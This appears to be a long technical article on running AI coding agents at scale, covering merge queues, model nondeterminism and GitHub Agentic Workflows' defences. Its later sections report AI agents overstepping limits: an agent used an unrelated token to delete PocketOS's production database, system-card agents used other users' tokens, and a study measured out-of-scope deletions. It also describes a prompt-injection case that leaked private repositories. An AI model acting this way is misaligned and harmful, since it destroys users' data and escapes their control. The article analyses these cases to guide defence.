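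Stored contents never change, so any machine can safely keep a copy. A request for a file goes first to a cache on the same machine, then to a regional cache and finally to the central server. Each cache has the file more than 99% of the time, so fewer than one request in 10,000 should reach the central server. Copying the code for a test run now takes seconds instead of minutes, and Scion needs 1/200 as much processing power and memory as the mirrors did.

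The main drawback, according to InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026), is the loss of the ability to work offline. If the shared servers failed, every agent could presumably stop at once. Scion also relies on Anthropic's own review and CI tools, so the company doesn't present it as a general replacement for Git.

Anthropic expects other companies to run into similar limits within six to twelve months. Most seem to be further from those limits than that. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that GitLab customers pushed code 50% more often than a year earlier and created 40% more pipelines. GitLab is building its own source control for agents and so has an incentive to emphasize this growth, which makes such modest figures fairly credible.

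### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Faster source control doesn't ensure that the merged code works. In Fowler's potion program, one developer changed a function while another was adding a call to it. If both had opened pull requests and the pipeline had tested each one against that morning's mainline, both could have passed. Git could have merged them without a conflict if they edited different files, but the merged program would have calculated the wrong duration. To catch this before merging, the pipeline has to test the two changes together.

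A merge queue does this by putting approved changes in order. It applies the first change to the latest mainline, runs the tests and merges the change if they pass. It then does the same with the next, so it tests each change together with everything merged before it.

The simplest queue handles one change at a time, so the length of a test run limits the number of merges. At 15 minutes per run, it can merge four changes an hour, or at most 96 a day. It would need test runs of under 35 seconds to keep up with Anthropic's May average, and under three seconds to handle 30,000 merges a day.

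Without a queue, the number of untested combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. At 2,500 merges a day, about 26 changes enter the mainline every 15 minutes, which makes 325 pairs. At 30,000 a day, there are about 312 changes and 48,500 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 breaks something, 2,500 merges a day produce a broken pair roughly every eight hours, and 30,000 produce about five every 15 minutes. The failure rate is invented, but at any fixed rate, twelve times as many merges would produce about 150 times as many broken pairs.

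### Batches and false failures

A queue can go faster by batching, which means testing several changes in one run and merging them all if the run passes. With batches of 20, the limit of 96 merges a day rises to 1,920.

Flaky tests take away much of this gain. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of setting off a false failure. A batch of 20 passes only if none of its changes does so, and the chance of that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. One batch in three therefore fails even though all the code is fine. If the queue simply runs failed batches again, then for batches of *n* changes and a false-failure rate of *p*:

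merges per day = 96 × n × (1 − p)ⁿ

| Changes per batch | Batches that pass, *p* = 2% | Merges per day | Batches that pass, *p* = 0.2% | Merges per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94 | 99.8% | 96 |
| 20 | 67% | 1,280 | 96% | 1,840 |
| 50 | 36% | 1,750 | 90% | 4,340 |
| 100 | 13% | 1,270 | 82% | 7,860 |

At a 2% false-failure rate, the queue merges the most changes with batches of about 50. Larger batches fail so often that fewer changes get through, and no batch size reaches Anthropic's May average. Cutting false failures to 0.2% raises the maximum about tenfold, to roughly 17,600 merges a day. A team merging thousands of changes a day has to fix a test that falsely fails once in 50 runs, though a team merging 20 can tolerate it.

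The formula assumes that larger batches run more tests, as they do when a pipeline selects only the tests relevant to each change. If every batch runs the same full set of tests, batch size has little effect on false failures, but each run takes longer. Anthropic does select tests, and its test-selection service also came under strain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of CI jobs rose 25-fold in six months and that engineers patched the service three times before finding a lasting solution.

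In one project, Anthropic avoided false failures by changing what it measured. Its engineers spent two weeks in August making the claude.ai website and desktop app faster. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) explains that timings varied too much between runs to determine whether a change should pass. Claude switched to deterministic counts, such as the number of instructions the processor executes, and a CI check then rejected any change that raised the count again. The count is only a proxy for speed (on one heavily used piece of code, 48% fewer instructions cut the time by 78%), but a harmless change won't fail just because a machine was busy.

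### Splitting batches and testing ahead

When a batch fails because of a real fault, the queue has to find the change responsible. It can split the batch in half, test each half, merge the one that passes and split the other again. With 20 changes, this takes up to five more rounds, or 75 minutes. A flaky test during this search can make the queue reject a good change.

Splitting can also hide a fault the queue is meant to catch. If two changes fail only together and end up in different halves, both halves pass. The queue therefore has to merge the first half and retest the second half on top of it.

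Speculative testing avoids the wait in a different way. The queue tests the first change alone, the first and second together, the first three together and so on, all at the same time. If every test run passes, all the changes can merge after 15 minutes. Zuul, a system used by the OpenStack cloud software project, has worked this way for more than a decade.

This takes much more computing than batching because every change gets its own test run. A failure also makes every run behind it useless, since those runs included a change that won't merge. With a 2% false-failure rate, the 20th run is useful only if the 19 changes ahead of it pass, which happens 68% of the time. Handling 30,000 merges a day would require about 312 changes in line at once, and the last run would be useful about 0.2% of the time.

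Queues can also use separate lanes for parts of the code that don't affect each other, so a billing change never waits for a mobile app change. This probably helps most in a large repository, but only if the team knows which parts are independent. If the billing code and the app share a library that nobody has listed, changes in the two lanes can still break each other.

### Testing after the merge

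Anthropic decided that a conventional merge queue would not work at its scale. Hundreds or thousands of changes can merge while one set of tests is running, according to the French article *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*. The company therefore focused on tests that run after a merge but before deployment, and Claude repairs the conflicts they find.

A bad combination of changes can now enter the mainline, though the tests should stop it before it reaches users. This weakens engineers' assumption that the mainline works. An agent that starts from a broken copy may spend its time on somebody else's bug. Searching old commits for the source of a fault also becomes harder when some of them never worked.

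Steve Yegge, a programmer, runs about 40 agents on an online game. According to Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, they make 175 to 250 commits a day, while a build takes half an hour. Yegge first built changes in batches of ten and split the batches that failed. Even with one build at a time, this could in theory have merged 480 changes a day, but the queue still grew to 166. Failed batches and the searches for the changes that broke them probably used up much of the capacity.

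Yegge now merges 120 to 150 commits at once and sends agents to fix whatever breaks. Julien Danjou objects that the agents that wrote the changes have finished by then, so the repairing agents must work out what the original agents were trying to do. A broken mainline does little harm to Yegge because he works alone on the project, but it would hold up a second team. Anthropic has many teams and tests after merging too, so the approach can work beyond a single developer. But Anthropic has its own models to make the repairs, and few companies could run as many.

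### Hashimoto and Danjou on merge queues

Danjou runs Mergify, which sells merge queues, and wrote about Yegge as part of a longer argument about whether merge queues have a future. Mitchell Hashimoto, who founded the infrastructure software company HashiCorp, had said on the *Pragmatic Engineer* podcast that merge queues work for people up to a certain scale. Hashimoto expects the process to become "completely untenable" with ten, a hundred or a thousand times as many changes, and sees this as a problem of releasing code, not of reviewing it. Hashimoto also has a stake in the question, as an adviser to a startup working on it.

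In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, Danjou agrees that a queue handling one change at a time will fail, but thinks removing the queue is a mistake. If many agents are trying to change the same code at once, the team needs one place where it decides what the mainline contains. Danjou would speed up the queue through batching, speculative testing and splitting. In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. AI Agents Need More*, Danjou (2026) adds separate lanes and suggests running lightweight checks on every push and heavier tests only in the queue.

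Danjou concedes that few companies have the computing budget for these methods and that flaky tests ruin the search for a faulty change. Danjou also concedes that a merge queue can't check whether the code makes sense as a whole. Ten changes may pass every test together and still leave the codebase with three versions of the same helper function. According to Danjou, a mainline that becomes consistent over time without a single point that every change must pass through would prove the bet on merge queues wrong.

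That was in June, and in October Anthropic described something close to it, which supports Hashimoto's view for companies merging many thousands of changes a day in one repository. But the table above suggests that a well-run queue with few flaky tests can handle more than a thousand a day, and most companies merge far fewer. For them, Danjou's advice seems better because it keeps the mainline working and the methods already exist.

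### Who approves changes at Anthropic

HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. At 15 minutes per change, reading a single day's 30,000 merged changes would take 7,500 hours, or a full day's work for more than 900 people. Anthropic therefore has to decide which changes people read.

Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team explained their rules in a public session in July, and Willison (2026) published the transcript in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. An internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works in the team's Slack channels, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. The figure covers one team, not all of Anthropic, and it doesn't show who approved the changes.

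An automated reviewer checks every pull request and often does most of the reviewing. Important areas of the code, such as the instructions built into Claude Code, also have a code owner, who is responsible for the quality of that code and must approve any change to it. Code owners manually review all the most critical changes to the core of the product. The automated reviewer is increasingly the only reviewer of changes to the product's outer layers.

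The team took more than six months to get this far. People reviewed everything at first, and the team ended human review only for files where the automated reviewer was catching every issue. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases, and a new model must do at least as well as the current one on the whole set before replacing it. Testing the reviewer against known faults, instead of just counting approvals, answers some of the doubts about AI reviewers.

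However, a perfect record on a limited number of cases doesn't rule out mistakes. If the reviewer has caught all of 50 known faults in a group of files, its true miss rate could still be around 6%. The record can also look perfect because nobody has noticed what the reviewer missed. Anthropic separately looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is an improvement, but the automated reviewer would have missed the rest too.

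Human approval also means different things in different projects. During the August speed project, engineers approved each of more than 3,000 changes, and Anthropic reports that none caused a customer-facing incident or had to be rolled back. That was about 300 changes per working day, when the whole company was merging around 10,000. The Scion team also reviews every change to the system, but its engineers now check what the change is meant to do instead of reading each line. They often had to tell Claude "no" when it broke a basic design constraint or prepared for hypothetical problems. Checking a change's purpose is a good way to catch unnecessary complexity, but a broken constraint may be visible only in the code.

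## An agent as a pipeline step: GitHub Agentic Workflows

Anthropic's automated reviewer works after the commit, so a model's judgment helps decide what merges. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets any team on GitHub easily run agents after the commit too. A new bug report, a failed test or a daily schedule can start an agent, which then chooses its own commands. Stripe and Spotify also put fixed steps around their agents, but those agents hand over a commit before the pipeline starts. In GitHub's workflows, the determinism assumption fails because the agent's commands can differ on every run and nobody can read them in advance.

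### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the server always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

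In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

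Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order of the additions depends on other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and batches get larger when the server is busy. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The resulting errors are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, an error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. A common explanation was that the order varies because the parallel cores of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gives exactly the same numbers each time.

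The lab solved this by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 repeated runs then gave identical output, but the server's throughput, the amount of text it produces in a given time, fell by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for repeatable output also slows down every other request in its batch, which cut the server's throughput by 56% in one test. That may be why engineers had mostly used the feature for debugging and verification.

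Several groups have since found faster methods. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a standard shape, so the server can keep most of its fast kernels. *Vosti* (2026) points out that consistent kernels also need the same input each time from the software that schedules requests and reuses stored calculations. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported repeatable output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. Teams that run open models on their own servers may soon get repeatable output with little slowdown, but teams that use commercial models depend on their providers to make the change.

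Small differences matter more in a coding agent's run than in a single answer, because each command affects what the agent sees next. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same agent at temperature 0 on 980 web development tasks. One run passed and the other failed on 113 of them (11.5%). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of its agents ten times on a standard set of programming tasks and found that temperature 0 never reduced the variation between runs. For one agent, the standard deviation of the score rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

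Even with perfect arithmetic, an agent's runs would vary for other reasons. An agent that runs every morning reads a repository that has changed since the day before. Its tools return new search results, newer packages and different error messages. Providers replace their models, and a different graphics processor or software version can change the numbers a model computes. GitHub's latest release can choose a model according to the type and difficulty of the task, so two runs of one workflow may use different models.

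A person who approves a pipeline file relies on being able to predict what it will do. Even if the model were fully deterministic, a reviewer wouldn't know beforehand which commands the agent was going to choose. Determinism would still be useful, because an engineer who had saved every input could replay a failed run exactly.

### From plain English to a locked workflow

GitHub's design accepts that the agent is unpredictable and tries to keep everything around it fixed. Suppose the team behind Fowler's potion program wants an agent to check every day whether the documentation still matches the code. The team writes one text file with two parts. The settings at the top specify the schedule, what the agent may read, which websites it may contact and what it may produce, in this case at most one pull request. The rest of the file contains the agent's instructions in ordinary English.

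A compiler turns this into a normal GitHub workflow file, the lock file. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the checks at this stage. The compiler rejects invalid settings, and in strict mode it also rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in website lists. It pins published actions to exact commit identifiers, because the tags used in ordinary workflows can be moved to different code.

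The lock file determines which jobs run, in what order and with what permissions, but it doesn't contain the agent's commands. GitHub loads the agent's English instructions at run time, so an edit to them takes effect on the next run without recompiling. A team should therefore review a change to the instructions as carefully as a change to a script, even though the lock file stays the same.

When the workflow starts, fixed code filters what the agent will read. This protects against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or bug report. The filter removes links to untrusted sites, disables embedded code and limits the length. In public repositories, the agent by default sees only content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. A workflow that sorts bug reports from strangers has to switch this last protection off, although it probably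 needs it most.

The agent then works in a container, an isolated environment on the pipeline's machine, and can read the repository but not change it. In an ordinary GitHub workflow, all steps share one environment, including any passwords in it. GitHub didn't want its agents to have access to any secrets, because a tricked agent could search the machine for credentials and publish them in a comment. A separate proxy therefore holds the key for the language model and adds it to the agent's requests.

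All web traffic goes through a firewall that allows only the listed sites. This partly restores the assumption that a pipeline declares its resources in advance. But a team can allow an entire package registry, such as the one for Python, and the agent can then install any package from it without the team having declared that package.

### Checking and applying the agent's changes

If the agent finds that the documentation leaves out the moon phase, it can write a correction, but it can't open a pull request. It can only save a proposed pull request, which the system holds until the agent has finished.

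A separate job then checks the proposal for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that this check is a language model, by default the same one that produced the proposal. Its results can therefore vary between runs, and it may miss the same problems as the agent. The system applies nothing if the check finds a threat or crashes. A team can add conventional security scanners or use them in place of the model.

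The remaining steps are deterministic code, which removes secrets and unapproved links, enforces the limit of one pull request and passes the proposed pull request to a job that has permission to open it. The limit would stop an agent that asked for 50 pull requests, and no job exists to carry out a request to delete the repository. The team can also require a person to approve the proposal before the job with write permission starts.

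The correction then goes through the pipeline like any other pull request. According to GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice*, agents in this design don't merge code.

Auditors can read the lock file to see what the agent was allowed to do, but they need the logs to see what it did. The firewall, the model proxy and the gateway to the agent's tools each keep a log. After an incident, these logs are a reasonable substitute for a list of commands, but they can't help someone decide whether to approve the workflow before it runs.

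### Current status and limits

GitHub Agentic Workflows became generally available on October 28, 2026, after a technical preview in February and a public preview in June. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) states that it works on every plan and repository on github.com. GitHub has not published adoption figures. In June, GitHub (2026) quoted the car retailer Carvana saying it uses the tool for changes across several repositories, but a testimonial doesn't show how often the agents succeed.

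GitHub limits each run to $10 of model use by default, and each workflow to $50 a day. Its example of these controls shows six runs of one workflow that sorts bug reports. The runs took 2.2 to 9.8 minutes and 9 to 44 rounds of model calls, and one reached its spending cap. A script doing the same job would normally vary much less.

The main limit is that the protections depend on the settings. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A team that finds it inconvenient to have writes held back can give the agent write access, so an auditor can't conclude much from hearing that a company uses Agentic Workflows.

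The default settings also have limits. The proxy hides the model key from the agent, but GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. A malicious package installed by the agent could probably send its own requests to the model at the team's expense. GitHub is previewing stronger isolation that gives the agent a small virtual machine.

None of these layers checks whether the agent is right. Suppose the agent misreads a function and "corrects" documentation that was accurate. The proposal passes because it contains no secret or malicious code and stays within the limit of one pull request, so a human reviewer has to notice the mistake.

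In one of GitHub's own experiments, an agent wrote more than 1,400 tests over 45 days for about $80, raising the share of code that the tests run from about 5% to nearly 100%. It submitted the tests in small daily batches of about 31 so people could review them. But coverage shows only that the tests ran the code, and an agent that derives a test from existing code can easily record a bug as the expected behavior.

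### Testing a step whose output varies

It is better to test the outcome of the agent's work than to compare its new documentation with an expected text, which would reject a correct answer in different words. The potion team could copy its repository, plant a false statement about moon phases and start the agent. A fixed script would check that the false statement is gone, only documentation files have changed and the documentation still builds. The agent should open no pull request on a second copy without an error, a check that catches an agent that always finds something to fix.

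One successful run isn't enough evidence, so the team has to repeat the test and decide what share of runs must pass. An individual pass rate can look better than it is if a process has many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A process with ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time fails about two times in five. To succeed 95% of the time overall, it would need each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Retries can help if a reliable check detects each failure. With one independent retry per step, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole process about 97.5% of the time. But a retry does little if the instructions are ambiguous and the agent misreads them the same way twice.

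Even a perfect record only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 60 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. At a failure rate of 5%, that chance is about 4.6%, so 60 clean runs are good evidence that the rate is below about 5%. After ten clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 26%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of this limit, so it takes about 300 clean runs to support a failure rate below 1%. The runs also have to resemble real work, since 60 successes on an easy repository are weak evidence about a difficult one.

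Teams that tolerate some failures need a threshold. The table shows how often agents of different quality would pass two possible tests.

| Agent's true success rate | Chance of at least 19 passes in 20 runs | Chance of at least 95 passes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | More than 99% |
| 95% | 74% | 62% |
| 90% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 7% | Less than 0.1% |

Twenty runs can't reliably separate a 90% agent from a 95% one. With a hundred runs, the test is much better at rejecting the 90% agent, but it also rejects the 95% agent more than a third of the time, because that agent's true rate is exactly at the threshold. A team content with 95% would do better with a lower threshold. If it required 90 passes in 100, the 95% agent would pass about 99% of the time and the 80% agent less than 1% of the time.

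Detecting a slight improvement takes far more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for a benchmark of 500 programming tasks: detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36, or 18,000 task attempts. Most teams therefore can't tell whether a small change to their instructions helped.

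The same paper recommends reporting both pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which requires all *k* to succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.999% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts, but only a 59% chance of solving it all five times. Pass^k is more relevant for a pipeline step that runs every day without supervision.

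Running 100 trials for every commit would be too expensive for most teams. Running them when the instructions, tools or model change makes more sense, as Anthropic does before replacing the model behind its automated reviewer. Scheduled runs are also useful because a provider can update a model without the team changing anything.

### Learning which steps are essential

Sometimes an agent tests a program by operating it through its windows and menus and reporting whether it works. *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* (Mittal and Sharma, 2026) describes how such a test can fail even though no code has changed. A slow network keeps a loading screen open for a few extra seconds. The agent waits and completes the task, but the pipeline reports a failure because it checks for a fixed sequence of screens.

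Their method, developed at Microsoft for GitHub's Copilot agent, uses 2 to 10 successful runs to learn which screens are essential. It combines recordings of these runs into a graph, with screens as points and actions as connections. Image comparison identifies screens that are nearly the same, and a language model decides the unclear cases. The method treats a screen as essential if every successful path passes through it. For example, when someone searches for text in a code editor, the search box appears on every path, but the loading screen doesn't appear on the fast ones. A new run passes if it reaches all the essential screens in the right order, whatever happens in between.

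In a test on a VS Code extension, the method correctly classified every run as a success or failure. The agent's own reports were right 82.2% of the time and identified only 60% of the cases they should have. The method was much weaker at distinguishing agent mistakes from product bugs, scoring 52.2% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The agent's own reports scored zero on this task. An engineer would still have to investigate many of the failures.

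The perfect score comes from a single test suite and probably won't hold everywhere. With so few recordings, an optional screen can look essential by chance. If a loading screen appears in 80% of successful runs, three recordings will all contain it about half the time, and the method will then reject a run that is too fast to show it. Ten recordings reduce that chance to 11%. The method also can't detect a screen that stays open too long, and it needs successful examples before it can test anything. The method still saves engineers from writing out every acceptable path by hand, and they can see which screen was missing.

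### Blocking and advisory steps

A team also has to decide whether an agent can stop other people's work. Rao (2025), an engineer at Wiser Solutions, tried both arrangements and described them in *AI in the Pipeline*, published by the computing association USENIX. Rao first put a language model between the tests and the human review. The model commented on changes, suggested tests and drafted release notes, and the pipeline waited for it to finish.

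Pipeline runs went from about 8 minutes to between 18 and 22. In a merge queue that tests one change at a time, an increase from 8 minutes to 20 would cut the maximum from 180 merges a day to 72. The model's output also contained confident errors, including advice to remove a library that the code was using, a recommendation of a JavaScript testing tool for a project in another language, and a false statement that a feature had been removed. Reviewers felt they had to address every comment, so the assistant added to their work.

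Rao then moved the model to a separate job that starts after the build and tests have passed and doesn't hold up the change. Conventional tools check the model's claims where they can. If it reports an unused library, for example, a linter looks for the same problem. Comments that no tool can confirm carry the label "Advisory." The job also drops answers that take longer than 30 seconds and switches itself off if costs get too high. In this form the model was useful, and one test it suggested, with an empty list as input, revealed a real bug.

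This is one engineer's experience with models from 2025. Current models are more accurate, and the delay might be shorter today. The argument for keeping agents advisory still holds, because a blocking agent that raises false alarms 2% of the time does the same damage as a test that falsely fails 2% of the time. In the merge queue example, that rate made a third of all batches of 20 fail. But when comments are only advisory, busy people can ignore the correct ones too. A good compromise, suggested by Rao's linter, is to let a finding block a change only when a deterministic tool confirms it.

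GitHub's threat check is an AI step that can block only what the agent proposed. If it raises a false alarm, the potion team loses one documentation fix, but nobody's build has to wait.

### Should an agent write a script instead?

A stricter position is that agents should only write scripts for the pipeline, not run in it. An agent would write the script once, a person would review it, and the pipeline would run the same commands every time. Any variation would occur before the commit, where pipelines have always allowed it. The script would also run faster than an agent, have no model costs and need no pass rate.

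GitHub accepts much of this, since it reserves agents for tasks that need judgment. For example, no short script can decide whether a paragraph of documentation still describes a function correctly. Spotify's 20,000-line script for updating Java libraries also shows the limits of fixed rules.

Conventional pipelines could do some of the work that GitHub presents as beyond them. In one of GitHub's demonstrations, an agent installed a project's dependencies every day, compared their help text with the previous day's and found a new, undocumented option. A script could install the packages, save the help text and compare the two versions. Only deciding whether the difference matters requires judgment, so the model could run only on days when the text has changed.

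GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) supports this kind of division. A program defines the steps, when to call an agent, and what to do with its answer. To investigate an outage, for instance, code collects the logs, several agents each analyze a different system, and code combines their findings. The order of the steps is fixed and an engineer can test it, although the agents' analyses still vary.

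For a repeated task, it is probably best to start with an agent and then replace as much of it as possible with scripts. The logs show which commands the agent used on each run. If the commands are the same every day, the team can have the agent turn them into a script and keep the model only for the decisions that still vary.

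## A credential the agent found: the PocketOS database deletion

GitHub keeps secrets away from the agents in its workflows because an agent may use any credential it can read. In April 2026, a coding agent did this at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. The agent found an access token that nobody had given it for its task and used it to delete the production database.

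### The deletion and the recovery

Founder Jer Crane published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using the AI code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. When it came across a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

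To do this, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, which programs use to control Railway's services. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also allowed every other operation, including deleting volumes.

The agent sent one request, and Railway, without asking for confirmation, deleted the volume that held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, April 24.

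The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Leib (2026) reports for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane reached Railway's CEO, Jake Cooper, on Sunday, and that Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, but he doesn't specify which copy the team restored.

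Crane and Railway agree about the token and the request, but the agent's reason is less certain. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That is plausible, but the model generated this explanation after the event, so it isn't a record of what led to the action.

### What a script would have done

If a deployment script has the wrong password for staging, it stops with an error. It can use only the resources named in its configuration, so a person has to supply the right password. An agent may instead try to solve the problem itself, using whatever it finds on the machine.

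Anthropic had already seen Claude Opus 4.6 use credentials it found. The model's system card, a report on testing, was published more than two months before the deletion. It describes an agent that had to open a pull request but wasn't logged in to GitHub. The agent searched an internal system, found another user's access token and used it, knowing whose it was. Another agent found a Slack token and posted a question in a public channel from its user's account.

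In the same tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to take destructive actions, including in scenarios about deleting data volumes. These results are consistent with what happened at PocketOS, because a model that fails less often on average will still fail sometimes when it is used in millions of sessions.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do more than a harmless request calls for. In one of its 500 scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

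Across all the scenarios, the share of runs with an out-of-scope action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending more on the product than on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code, which had its permission checks switched off, and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

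These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because every scenario contains a temptation. A manual check of 50 runs also suggests about a quarter of the violations were false alarms. But even a low rate matters for a fleet. If each of 50 sessions has an independent 1.1% chance of overstepping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.989⁵⁰, or about 42%.

Clear instructions help somewhat. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, removing a statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. With another model, the effect shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios. PocketOS had written safety rules into its project settings, but the agent still deleted the volume.

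### The limits of a permission review

If someone at PocketOS had reviewed the agent's permissions that morning, they would probably have listed the repository, the staging environment and the staging credentials. They would have left out the domain token, because the task had nothing to do with domains.

To include it, the reviewer would have had to find every credential the agent could read, work out what each one allowed, and check whether it gave access to more credentials, since a token for one service may open a store of passwords for others. The second step would have failed at PocketOS, because Crane didn't know what the token could do.

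Even a complete inventory shows only what an agent could use, because its actual choices depend on the obstacles it meets during the run. The inventory also goes out of date as soon as someone saves another token. A reviewer can therefore set an upper limit on an agent's access, but must assume the agent may use anything within that limit.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes the same problem as a gap between what people ask an agent to do and what it can do. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of software flaws.) Its examples include credentials broader than the task requires and development sessions that can reach production. Installing an update rarely closes such a gap because there may be no faulty software to repair, so the team has to remove the access.

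### Tools from connected servers

Agents also discover tools during a run. Many connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server sends the agent a list of the tools it offers. A configuration file may name the server, but the server's operator can add tools later. A connection that someone approved for reading bug reports could then gain the ability to delete them.

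Connected servers bring more credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which needed credentials. Just over half relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which work for anyone who obtains them, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting an application limited access. A separate survey found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them still valid.

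A tool can do damage without a new credential. In a 2025 case Ganesan describes, an attacker hid instructions in a bug report in a public repository. An agent connected to GitHub's MCP server read the report, followed the instructions and copied the contents of private repositories into a public pull request. The agent's token gave access to every repository the user could open, though the task required only one.

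### Packages that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it, which is known as slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on almost 40,000 programming questions each. In November Churilov checked the package names in their answers against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of all package mentions referred to invented packages, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024.

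All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers don't seem to be exploiting this widely yet. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, even among names that Churilov had accidentally made public. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

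If a fleet's agents name 10,000 packages in a month and 4% are invented, that is 400 invented names. If 1% of those now exist, roughly four installations will fetch a package that the fleet's users know nothing about. Churilov tested single answers, whereas an agent usually tries to install the package, gets an error if it doesn't exist and looks for another. Retrying reduces the number of broken programs but doesn't protect against an attacker, because the installation succeeds once someone has registered the name.

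Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer and flagged 179 of 823 package names. Half of these did not exist, and the rest were real packages with descriptions that a classifier marked as suspicious. Some of the real packages were probably harmless (one belongs to Mozilla), but others looked like imitations of better-known packages.

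A lockfile doesn't solve this either if the agent writes the entry itself, because every later build then installs the same malicious package. Installation can also run the package's code on the developer's machine before anyone reviews a pull request, and that code can look for credentials. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, malicious versions of Nx, a real and popular build tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and started AI coding tools already installed there to help search for them.

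### What each remedy would have changed

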